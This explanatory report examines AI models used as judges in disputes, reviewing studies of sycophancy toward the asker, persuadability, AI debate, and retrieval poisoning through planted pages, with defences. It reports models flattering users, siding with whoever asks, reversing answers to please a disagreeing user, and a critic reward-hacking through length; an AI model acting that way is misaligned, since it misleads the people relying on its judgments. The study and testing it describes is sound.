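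In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed data that Anthropic had collected on which answers people preferred. They described each answer by 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic it was, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. When the other features were equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

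On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that OpenAI had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. A contractor told that he will win is more likely to give a thumbs up than one told to fix the crack first.

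Two studies from late 2026 suggest that approval is only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human comparisons between answers, including the one Anthropic had collected. In that set, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In a newer set, built to represent diverse values across five countries, the figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, but not all of it. When users of the public website Chatbot Arena made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer still won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points.

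Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three small models after each stage of training. After training on example conversations, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in only four of nine tests, by 4.2 points on average. However, larger commercial models that had learned from human preferences wrote many of the example conversations, so the small models may have picked up the effects of approval from those conversations.

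Developers can also reward agreement by accident when an AI model does the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose those values because they expected an effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results.

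### The same conflict told from each side

Reddit readers may be wrong about who was to blame, so a better test presents the same conflict from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 posts in which readers had cleared the writer and paired each with a version told by the other person in the conflict. The model had to say only whether the teller was in the wrong. The table shows how often it cleared both tellers in the programming interface that developers use and in the consumer app, which the researchers tested in May 2026.

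| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the app sided with both tellers about twice as often as the programming interface did. An operator who tests a model through the programming interface could therefore underestimate how sycophantic the app is to a homeowner. Chance explains little of this difference, because in 91% of cases the apps gave the same result all three times the researchers asked. Klem and Peters think companies' instructions to sound warm may be partly responsible, but their experiment couldn't identify the cause. They also suggest that Chinese social norms may explain why DeepSeek's app sided with both tellers less often than its programming interface did, which seems doubtful because that interface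 had the highest rate of all.

These percentages overstate favouritism in one way, because a model can clear both parties without favouring whoever is asking. Each party leaves things out, so the model may clear both because it accepts each account as accurate. An honest human judge who heard only the contractor might also clear the contractor. Sometimes neither party was in the wrong, and clearing both is correct.

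Christian and Mazor removed the first of these problems by always showing the model both accounts. They wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as loans, inheritances and overhanging trees, and asked whether the model sided with "you" or "them". They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" or "their side". Switching the labels shifted GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.3 on the log-odds scale. In an evenly balanced dispute, that shift would take a model from 99% certain that one person was right to 99% certain that the other was. The small model Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 16.1 and favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other person in a minority of them.

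Both of those models are old, but the result still matters for system design because it shows that giving the AI judge both files doesn't necessarily stop it from favouring the asker.

A model may also have more information about the asker than the question contains, because many chatbots store a profile of each user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message suggested the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it. A contractor who writes "I know I'm right about this" may therefore get worse advice than one who asks what he has missed.

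### Experts who know who hired them

Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses, because one side usually chooses and pays them. An expert who helps the prosecution may have changed her opinion to suit the prosecution, or prosecutors may have hired her because she already held that opinion.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers had originally offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day training workshop in exchange for the work. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert used two standard tests to score how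 dangerous four sex offenders were.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The other differences were smaller, and the researchers conclude only that some experts showed allegiance to the side they thought they worked for. The effect could be larger in real cases, because lawyers can also choose an expert whose opinion suits them.

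The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the bias was much stronger on the more subjective of the two tests. If AI judges behave the same way, the asker's identity would have little effect on their answer when the question is whether the crack is wider than 2 mm, and more when it is whether the contractor's work was "reasonable". An operator can leave less room for bias by asking whether the work meets a specific measurement, wherever the contract or the building code gives one.

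Unlike an expert witness, who has to know who hired her in order to bill them, an AI judge doesn't need to know who is asking.

### Hiding who asks

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model not to favour the person asking, but this can bias it against them. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, its average preference moved from 9.3 in the user's favour to 5.9 against. Telling it to ignore which person was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, left a smaller bias towards the user. None of these instructions reduced Qwen's bias much.

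Removing the information worked better, as it had in the tests on race and gender. The fresh copy received the two accounts labelled with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", and its answer went to the model whose prompt showed who was asking. GPT-4.1 adopted that answer 79% of the time, and the remaining bias was much smaller than with any instruction. But GPT-4.1 adopted answers that favoured the user more often (83%) than those that didn't (76%). An operator can avoid this bias by using the fresh copy's answer directly.

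The extra call to the model takes time and money, though probably very little compared with a $40,000 claim. Complete redaction is harder. In the earlier tests, GPT-4.1 sometimes redacted the case itself. Even when told to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in a third of these cases. In a building dispute, a file with thirty documents from the contractor and two from the homeowner would also reveal who was asking. Labeling the parties with random letters can't fix that, so the operator has to collect both sides' files before asking the model anything.

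### Telling the case in the third person

An asker without access to the software can hide his role by writing "a contractor claims $40,000" instead of "I am claiming $40,000". There is some evidence that this helps. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same opinion, stated either as the user's own or as another person's. According to the review in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, models followed the opinion more often when it was in the first person. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made almost no difference.

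But changing the grammar of an account can affect more than sycophancy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used an AI model to rewrite 2,939 Reddit conflicts while keeping the facts the same. Some versions stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's style, and others called the writer "the main person". These changes of viewpoint altered 24.3% of the verdicts from four models. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5%, about as much as the models varied when they judged an identical text again.

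Removing sycophancy should change some verdicts, so the altered ones aren't necessarily worse. They were most common in ambiguous conflicts, where no verdict is clearly right, and the experiment gives operators no reason to assume that the third-person verdict is correct. A third-person story can also remain one-sided. A contractor who writes one can still claim that "the contractor" finished the work on time and "the homeowner" refused to pay.

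### Letting someone neutral write the question

The wording of a question can convey the asker's view. *This Is a Good Paper, Right? (2026)* cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which sycophancy rose as users moved from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. In a contract dispute, a neutral person, such as a mediator or court clerk, could replace the parties' questions with "What sum, if any, does the contract now require the homeowner to pay?" This wording doesn't mention who is asking and allows an answer of zero.

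None of these studies measured what a neutral questioner adds in a real dispute, so the case for one is indirect. Sounding confident doesn't always help the asker. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the models often blamed the writer more. A neutral question would also protect parties from being blamed for sounding defensive.

The neutral person still has to choose a format, which can change the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where the instructions appeared. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same in all three formats. The parties should therefore see the question and the format before the AI judge runs, while they can still object without knowing who will benefit. This takes them some time, and they may have to pay the neutral person's fee.

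### Training and worked examples

Whether training appears to reduce or increase a model's sycophancy depends on what developers measure. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model, on Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. After the model was trained on comparisons, the share of its answers that accepted the writer's account of the situation fell from 88% to 71%, but the share that validated the writer's feelings rose from 74% to 88%.

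Validating someone's feelings may not be a fault. *FIGS* (2026) criticises tests that count warmth as sycophancy, because a reply can be kind and still tell the user he was wrong. Deliberately cold replies written for the study passed an existing test but mostly failed the paper's own standard for appropriate empathy. Training a model to pass that test could make it unpleasant without making it fairer. Developers of an AI judge should measure whether its verdict depends on who is asking.

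Cheng and colleagues found that neither prompting nor further training easily removed some kinds of social sycophancy. Worked examples may help more than a bare instruction. *SWAY* (2026) gave a model ten examples in which it reasoned through how the answer would look if the user had assumed something different. This significantly reduced sycophancy on debatable questions. The examples make every prompt longer, but an operator can add them without retraining the model.

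### Asking from both sides and comparing

The two-sided question test measures how much sycophancy remains after these safeguards. For the $40,000 dispute, the operator would prepare four versions of the case that differ only in who is asking and the order of the files. The contractor asks in two versions and the homeowner in the other two, and each of them asks once with each file order. Every version asks how much is due today. Without that date, the AI could tell the contractor "you will be owed the money" and the homeowner "you owe nothing yet", and both could be true if the contract lets the homeowner wait for repairs before paying.

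Suppose the operator runs each version 50 times. The AI judge awards the full $40,000 in 80% of the runs where the contractor asks and 30% of those where the homeowner asks. Since nothing else differed, the gap of 50 percentage points comes from the asker's identity, apart from a little chance variation. The operator should run the case with no asker named and send a human the point on which the answers diverged, probably whether the crack entitled the homeowner to withhold payment. The operator shouldn't award $20,000 as a compromise, because no term of the contract supports that figure.

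A gap close to zero shows that the asker's identity made little difference to this model, with this file and this wording. The ruling may still be wrong, since a planted page on crack widths or a prejudice against builders would affect all four versions equally. A model can also be consistent by being vague, for example by telling both people that they have a point, so the test needs answers that can conflict, such as sums of money.

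The test requires 200 runs instead of one, and it only detects the bias. Any improvement in the ruling depends on what the operator does next.

### When an advisor may take a side

The contractor could reasonably object that he never asked for a neutral opinion. A lawyer he hired would look for his best arguments, and the homeowner could hire one too. On this view, a chatbot that serves whoever is asking does no harm, because an arbitrator will hear both sides.

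Such loyalty is legitimate, but it requires the advisor to be accurate. A good lawyer would warn the contractor about the crack before he paid $2,500 to file his claim, while a sycophantic chatbot would let him pay. Many disputes never reach an arbitrator, and two people who have each been told they are right have less reason to settle. Lee (2026), in Prism Agenda, describes the published version of the experiment on sycophantic and non-sycophantic models, which had 2,405 participants. After one conversation with the sycophantic model, people felt surer that they were right and were less willing to make up with the other person. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, so users' ratings alone won't reveal the problem.

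Whether a chatbot should advise or judge depends on what the asker requests and who will rely on the answer. A contractor who says "Write the strongest letter you can for me" is asking for an advocate, and the chatbot can leave out the homeowner's arguments as long as it invents nothing. If he asks "Am I owed this money?", he is asking for a judgment, and the chatbot should give him the same answer it would give the homeowner, even if only he will read it. The same applies if he plans to show her the answer as a neutral opinion, or if an arbitrator will use it.

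The same AI system shouldn't advise a party and judge the case, because private coaching by the judge would be ex parte contact. If each party has a separate advisor, the operator should label its output as advice for one side. If a contractor in a dispute with a homeowner forwards that advice to the AI judge, it enters the record as his argument, and the homeowner gets a copy.

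## How far open argument sways an AI judge

When the contractor forwards his advisor's letter as argument, both the letter and the homeowner's reply should influence the AI judge, because a judge who never changed her mind would give neither side a real hearing. But persuadability is a worry because the ruling shouldn't depend on which side has the more skilled advocate.

### Measuring persuadability

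Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how AI judges handle this tension. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each appeal had at least one dissenting judge, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words, covering both sides of every case. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different advocates, and picked a winner.

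The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out. If a judge paid no attention to the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Pairwise persuadability measures how far the results depart from that:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials each of two advocates won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won. The score depends on the advocates as well as the judge, because two equally good advocates would produce a score close to 0 with any judge.

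All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some degree. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58–71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These were unusually hard cases, and the advocates should matter less when a clear contract term settles the dispute. The researchers didn't give human judges the same arguments, so the results don't show whether AI judges are easier to sway than people. Companies have also released stronger models since. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a later test of AI jurors in criminal cases, found that early impressions were hard to shift and that an emotional statement by the defendant could help or hurt him.

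### Which side comes first

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11% of trials judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% of those judged by GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Some judges consistently favoured one position, such as Mistral Small, which chose the party presented second 65% of the time. GPT-5-nano had no overall leaning, choosing the first party 51% of the time, so an operator who checked only for a leaning would miss how often its rulings changed with the order.

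Some rulings would have changed even without the swap, because models vary from run to run. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs could disagree on up to 15% of rulings, so the 11% that changed after the swap may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, so chance would explain changes in at most 6% of its rulings, but swapping the order changed 18%. The comparison is rough, since arguments may make a model more or less consistent, but it suggests that order affected Claude and may not have affected Gemini.

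### Hearing one side or both

Suttle and Lillis also ran one-sided trials. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then received an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. In one version, the argument came in a new prompt that omitted the judge's earlier answer. In the other, it came as the user's reply in a conversation that included that answer.

The table compares these trials with the two-sided ones. It uses the higher reasoning setting for each model that had one, except GPT-5-nano. The one-sided figures for Gemini come from version 3.1 Pro, which replaced 3 Pro during the research.

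| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing | Judge changed its answer, new prompt | Judge changed its answer, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 77% |

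Claude changed its answer five times as often when the conversation included its own earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, since the argument then came from a user who plainly disagreed with Claude. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen changed their answers less often when the conversation included their earlier answers, perhaps because they anchored on them. The facts and the argument were the same in both versions, so the law explains neither difference.

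A judge that hears two opposing advocates has no single user to please, which removes much of this problem. The problem can return if the losing party gets to object to a draft ruling. An operator who allows objections should put the objection and the other side's answer into a new session, instead of letting the loser argue with the judge in the old one.

The one-sided trials also show why a low persuadability score can mislead. In the two-sided trials, GPT-5-nano looked like the most independent judge in the table, but in the one-sided trials a single opposing argument changed its answer about 80% of the time. It probably couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better and chose partly at random, and a judge that chose entirely at random would score close to 0. Gemini's low score is more reassuring because one-sided arguments rarely changed its answer either.

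### Better points or better writing

A strong advocate might win by raising a point the judge had overlooked, which should improve the ruling, or by making the same points more persuasively. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write half their arguments from the facts alone and half with a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up.

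It helped only a little. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, giving only one side the summary. That side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, winning 51–68% of the time. An argument's content therefore matters, but much of the gap between advocates must come from something else, such as how they chose, ordered and explained their points.

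The number of arguments also affected some judges' decisions, but in different directions. The advocate who made more arguments won 59% of trials before the small Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but 43% before Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting. A party who knew which model would decide the case could adjust how many arguments to make.

Removing emotional or boastful language may do little to protect AI judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 ways of writing explanations to mislead AI judges that look at images. It found almost no relation between how rhetorical the explanations were and how badly they misled the judges.

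AI judges may also value different things from lawyers, so a lawyer may misjudge which brief will persuade one. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments that Suttle and Lillis had collected, each pair written for the same side of the same case. The AI judges had found GPT-5.1's arguments the most persuasive and GPT-4o's the least. Both graduates also rated GPT-5.1's highest, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their ratings are a weak standard.

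### When debate makes a judge more accurate

Experiments on AI debate can show whether hearing arguments makes a judge more accurate because they use questions with known answers, unlike hard appeals, which have no agreed answer. Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

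In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but not consistently when the judge had the same information. One-sided advice did worse than debate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in these experiments arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges, one-sided advice produced larger gains than debate when the advice was right and larger losses when it was wrong.

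In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debated claims about little-known technologies in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

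AI judges benefited from debate less reliably than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The people had more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

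*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for such differences. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as though it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an operator can ask the judge to check claims. If the contractor cites clause 12, for example, the AI judge should quote the clause before accepting his reading of it.

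In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) found that when models debated each other, a stronger partner helped more if it was honest but exposed the other model to more error if it set out to mislead.

Rhetorical tricks can still sway a judge when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. This moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's decision, so tricks picked at random might have less effect.

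### When one side has the better advocate

Suppose the contractor pays for a strong AI advocate and the homeowner uses a free, older one. If the case is evenly balanced and the ruling is all or nothing, we can use the persuadability score to estimate roughly what the contractor's advantage is worth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23 in the most unequal pairing, meaning the stronger advocate won 73% of the time instead of 50%. On a $40,000 claim, those extra 23 percentage points would be worth about $9,200. The score comes from appeals, not building disputes, but it shows why a party might spend thousands of dollars on better arguments about the same facts.

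Unequal advocacy can also affect how accurate a ruling is. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of real Chinese civil cases and had an AI model score each ruling against the actual judgment. In 30 cases, the average score was 5.47 with ordinary advocates, 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and 4.91 with a stronger defendant. The researchers think a stronger plaintiff sets out the claims more clearly, which helps the judge organise the ruling. Alternatively, plaintiffs might have won most of the real cases, so any push towards the plaintiff would raise the score.

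The weaker side may not notice its disadvantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users with less capable agents lost money to stronger agents. Bargaining differs from arguing before a judge, but an operator shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the parties were evenly matched.

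AI could also narrow the gap. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that AI agents could amplify the advantages of the wealthy, but that widely available agents could reduce existing disadvantages by doing work that once required expensive experts. A homeowner who can't afford a lawyer to answer a thirty-page filing may do better with a mediocre AI advocate than with none, even if the contractor has a better one.

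### Evening the contest

Word limits stop one side from winning through volume. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Limits don't make advocates equally skilled, either. Every advocate in Suttle and Lillis's trials had the same 300 words, and the best still beat the weakest up to 90% of the time.

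Giving both sides equal tools addresses differences in skill more directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposals, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would be hard to enforce in a dispute, because the contractor could draft his brief with a stronger model and submit it through the approved one. Having the operator give both sides a free assistant is more practical, provided the assistant argues well. The contractor could still buy a better one, but his advantage would probably be smaller.

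The two-sided question test already runs the case with each side's file first. If the usual winner changes with the order, a human should decide. This removes the arbitrary advantage of file order, but a side with a better brief keeps that advantage in either order.

To control for differences in writing, the operator could have a separate model restate both cases in the same plain format, with each claim followed by its evidence and the other side's answer. The parties would correct the restatement before the AI judge read it. The operator could then compare the ruling with one based on the original briefs. If the contractor won only with the originals, either his writing had helped him or the restatement had lost a good point, and a person would need to check which.

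None of these experiments tested a neutral restatement in this form, and a poor one could do harm. Chen and colleagues' simulated trials relied on summaries of the earlier stages. When a much smaller model wrote those summaries, the average score fell from 5.47 to 5.00, even though the judge and advocates stayed the same.

A panel of different models might make it harder for a party to win by appealing to one model's preferences, but the panel's procedure matters. When Carro and colleagues made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus after a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When seven varied judges discussed the case without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%.

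Neither restatement nor a panel can supply an argument the homeowner never made. Suppose the contract lets her withhold payment until the contractor repairs the crack, but her brief doesn't mention the clause. If the AI judge argued the point for her, it would take her side. It can instead ask both parties what the clause means for the claim and give both the same time to answer. The contractor then has a fair chance to reply, and the ruling no longer depends on whether the homeowner's advocate found the clause.

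## Detecting and repairing a tainted judgment

Suppose the contractor wins his $40,000, and a month later the homeowner learns that the AI judge had read the trade group's page on cracks, which nobody had shown her. She asks for a new decision, so someone has to work out whether the page changed the result. Courts face the same problem when an outsider has spoken to a juror, and they can't rerun the trial without the contact to see whether the verdict changes.

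### What courts presume about contact with jurors

Elmer Remmer was on trial for tax evasion when a man told a juror that the juror could profit from a verdict in Remmer's favour. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated while the trial was still running. The judge and prosecutors decided that the man had been joking. Nobody told the defence, which learned of the incident from newspapers after the jury had convicted Remmer.

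In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about a pending criminal case is "presumptively prejudicial", and that the government has a heavy burden to show it was harmless. The Court sent the case back for a hearing in which the defence could take part. Even an offer to the juror meant to help Remmer could have hurt him, because the juror might have feared that people would think he had been bribed if he voted to acquit. According to *Iceberg Ahead* (Rumschlag, 2021), it later emerged that the juror had told two others about the "terrific pressure" he felt. In 1956 the Court ordered a new trial.

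Later decisions weakened the presumption. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), a juror in a murder trial had applied for a job as an investigator with the prosecutor's office. The U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction stand and described the remedy as a hearing at which the defendant can prove actual bias. The Court cited *Remmer*, although that decision had put the burden on the government. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), the Court declined to presume prejudice when alternate jurors sat in on deliberations.

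Neither decision overruled *Remmer*, and lower courts now disagree about its presumption. By Rumschlag's count, eight federal appeals courts and 28 states keep some form of it, though many first require the defendant to show that the contact happened or was serious. Two federal appeals courts and 15 states reject or doubt it. Another federal appeals court and the remaining seven states leave the matter to the trial judge.

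### Why jurors can't explain their verdict

The burden of proof often decides these cases because the most direct evidence is inadmissible. Under *Rule 606. Juror's Competency as a Witness*, jurors may testify that outside information or an outside influence reached them, but not about how it affected anyone's vote. *Warger v. Shauers* lists a third exception, for mistakes in completing the verdict form. In 2017 the Supreme Court also allowed evidence that a juror had clearly relied on racial stereotypes to convict.

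The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tanner v. United States* (1987) shows how much the rule excludes. After a fraud trial, a juror said that the jury had been "on one big party". He said that seven jurors drank at lunch, four regularly smoked marijuana, two used cocaine and some fell asleep during the trial. The Court held 5–4 that jurors could not testify about this, because drink and drugs were not an outside influence. The majority wanted to protect frank discussion in the jury room, keep losing parties from harassing jurors, and preserve public trust in verdicts by ordinary people.

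A defendant who has to prove bias can therefore show that the contact happened but not how it affected the jurors. Rumschlag quotes Justice Brennan's remark that when no evidence can be obtained, assigning the burden of proof merely announces "a predetermined conclusion". Letting jurors testify might not help much, because they judge their own bias poorly.

Most of the reasoning in *Tanner* doesn't apply to an AI judge, which has no privacy to protect and can't be harassed. But questioning the judge about its ruling is still a poor test for improper influence, because a model's explanations can omit things that influenced it.

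### When private contact voids an agency's decision

Courts reviewing an agency's decision can ask the decision-makers what happened. In 1981 the air traffic controllers' union, PATCO, held an illegal strike, and the Federal Labor Relations Authority stripped it of the right to represent controllers. While the case was pending, the head of a teachers' union had dinner with a member of the authority and spent the last ten or fifteen minutes discussing how to discipline striking unions. The transportation secretary also telephoned two members and urged a quick decision.

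The D.C. Circuit ordered a special hearing into these contacts. In *PATCO v. FLRA* (1982), it held that improper contact makes a decision voidable, so a court may set it aside but doesn't have to. The test is whether the contact "irrevocably tainted" the process and made the result unfair. The court listed five considerations:

- how serious the contact was
- whether it may have influenced the decision
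- whether the party that made it benefited
- whether the other side didn't know what was said and so couldn't answer
- whether a new proceeding would serve a useful purpose.

The court let the decision stand. The dinner guest had made no threats or promises, the union had already made his arguments openly, and the union lost anyway. A new proceeding looked futile because every member of the authority testified that he would vote the same way again.

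That last reason depends on officials' accounts of their own minds, which may be no more reliable than jurors'. An AI judge's operator can measure the influence, and a new decision costs little, so futility is a weaker reason to refuse one. In the $40,000 dispute, the homeowner also never saw the page, which favoured the side that won.

### Running the case again

The operator can restore the AI judge to its state before it read the page by starting a new session with the same model and the same file. Suppose he runs the case 200 times with the page and 200 times without it. The contractor wins 124 runs with the page (62%) and 96 without it (48%), a difference of 14 percentage points.

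Some of that difference could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the operator repeated the whole test, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 14-point gap, from about 4 to 24 points. If the page had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in only about 0.5% of such tests. The page therefore probably helped the contractor, but the operator would need more runs to tell whether it helped him a little or a lot.

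| Runs of each version | Contractor's wins | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% and 48% | −5 to 33 points |
| 200 | 62% and 48% | 4 to 24 points |
| 1,000 | 62% and 48% | 10 to 18 points |

The test shows that the page changed the contractor's chances, but not whether it decided this award. If the page never turned a win into a loss, 14 of every 62 wins depended on it, or about 23%. He would probably have won this award anyway.

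Some operators set the model to always pick the most likely token, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. The test then effectively compares one ruling made with the page to one made without it. The operator can get more information by varying details that shouldn't affect the ruling, such as the order of the files, and making the same changes in both versions.

Reruns also can't expose a crack standard that someone planted in the training data, because every run would start with it.

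### Removing only the improper part

If an AI judge reaches a different result when a case is rerun without some of the material, that doesn't prove the material tainted the judgment, because relevant evidence should affect the result. A contractor accused of bad work would probably win more often without a photograph of the cracked wall, but that is no reason to remove the photograph. Someone first has to decide under the rules what the judge should not have seen, and the rerun then measures only how much that material affected the result.

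The two versions of the file should differ only in the item being tested. For example, to test the effect of the homeowner's settlement offer, the operator should mask only the offer, because deleting her whole email would also remove the date of her first complaint.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) automates this kind of search for planted text. Its tool, RAGCharacter, saves a full record of how an AI system produced an answer. If someone later flags the answer as wrong, the tool masks suspect phrases in the retrieved passages one at a time, keeps the surrounding text and asks the model again. If the wrong answer disappears when a phrase is masked, that phrase is a likely cause. In tests of five kinds of attack on six models, the tool gave the best overall balance between finding planted words and avoiding flagging harmless ones. It works without access to the model's weights, so an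 operator could use it with a commercial model. The tests used factual questions, where a wrong answer is easier to recognise than in a close dispute.

Searching again can hide the effect of a planted page. If the operator removes the trade group's page and has the AI judge search again, another member's page may take its place, and the first page will look harmless. The RAGForensics system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore keeps retrieving and checking texts until no poisoned ones remain among the top results. The operator should hold the other search results fixed when measuring one page's effect, but he has to remove all the planted pages to produce a clean ruling.

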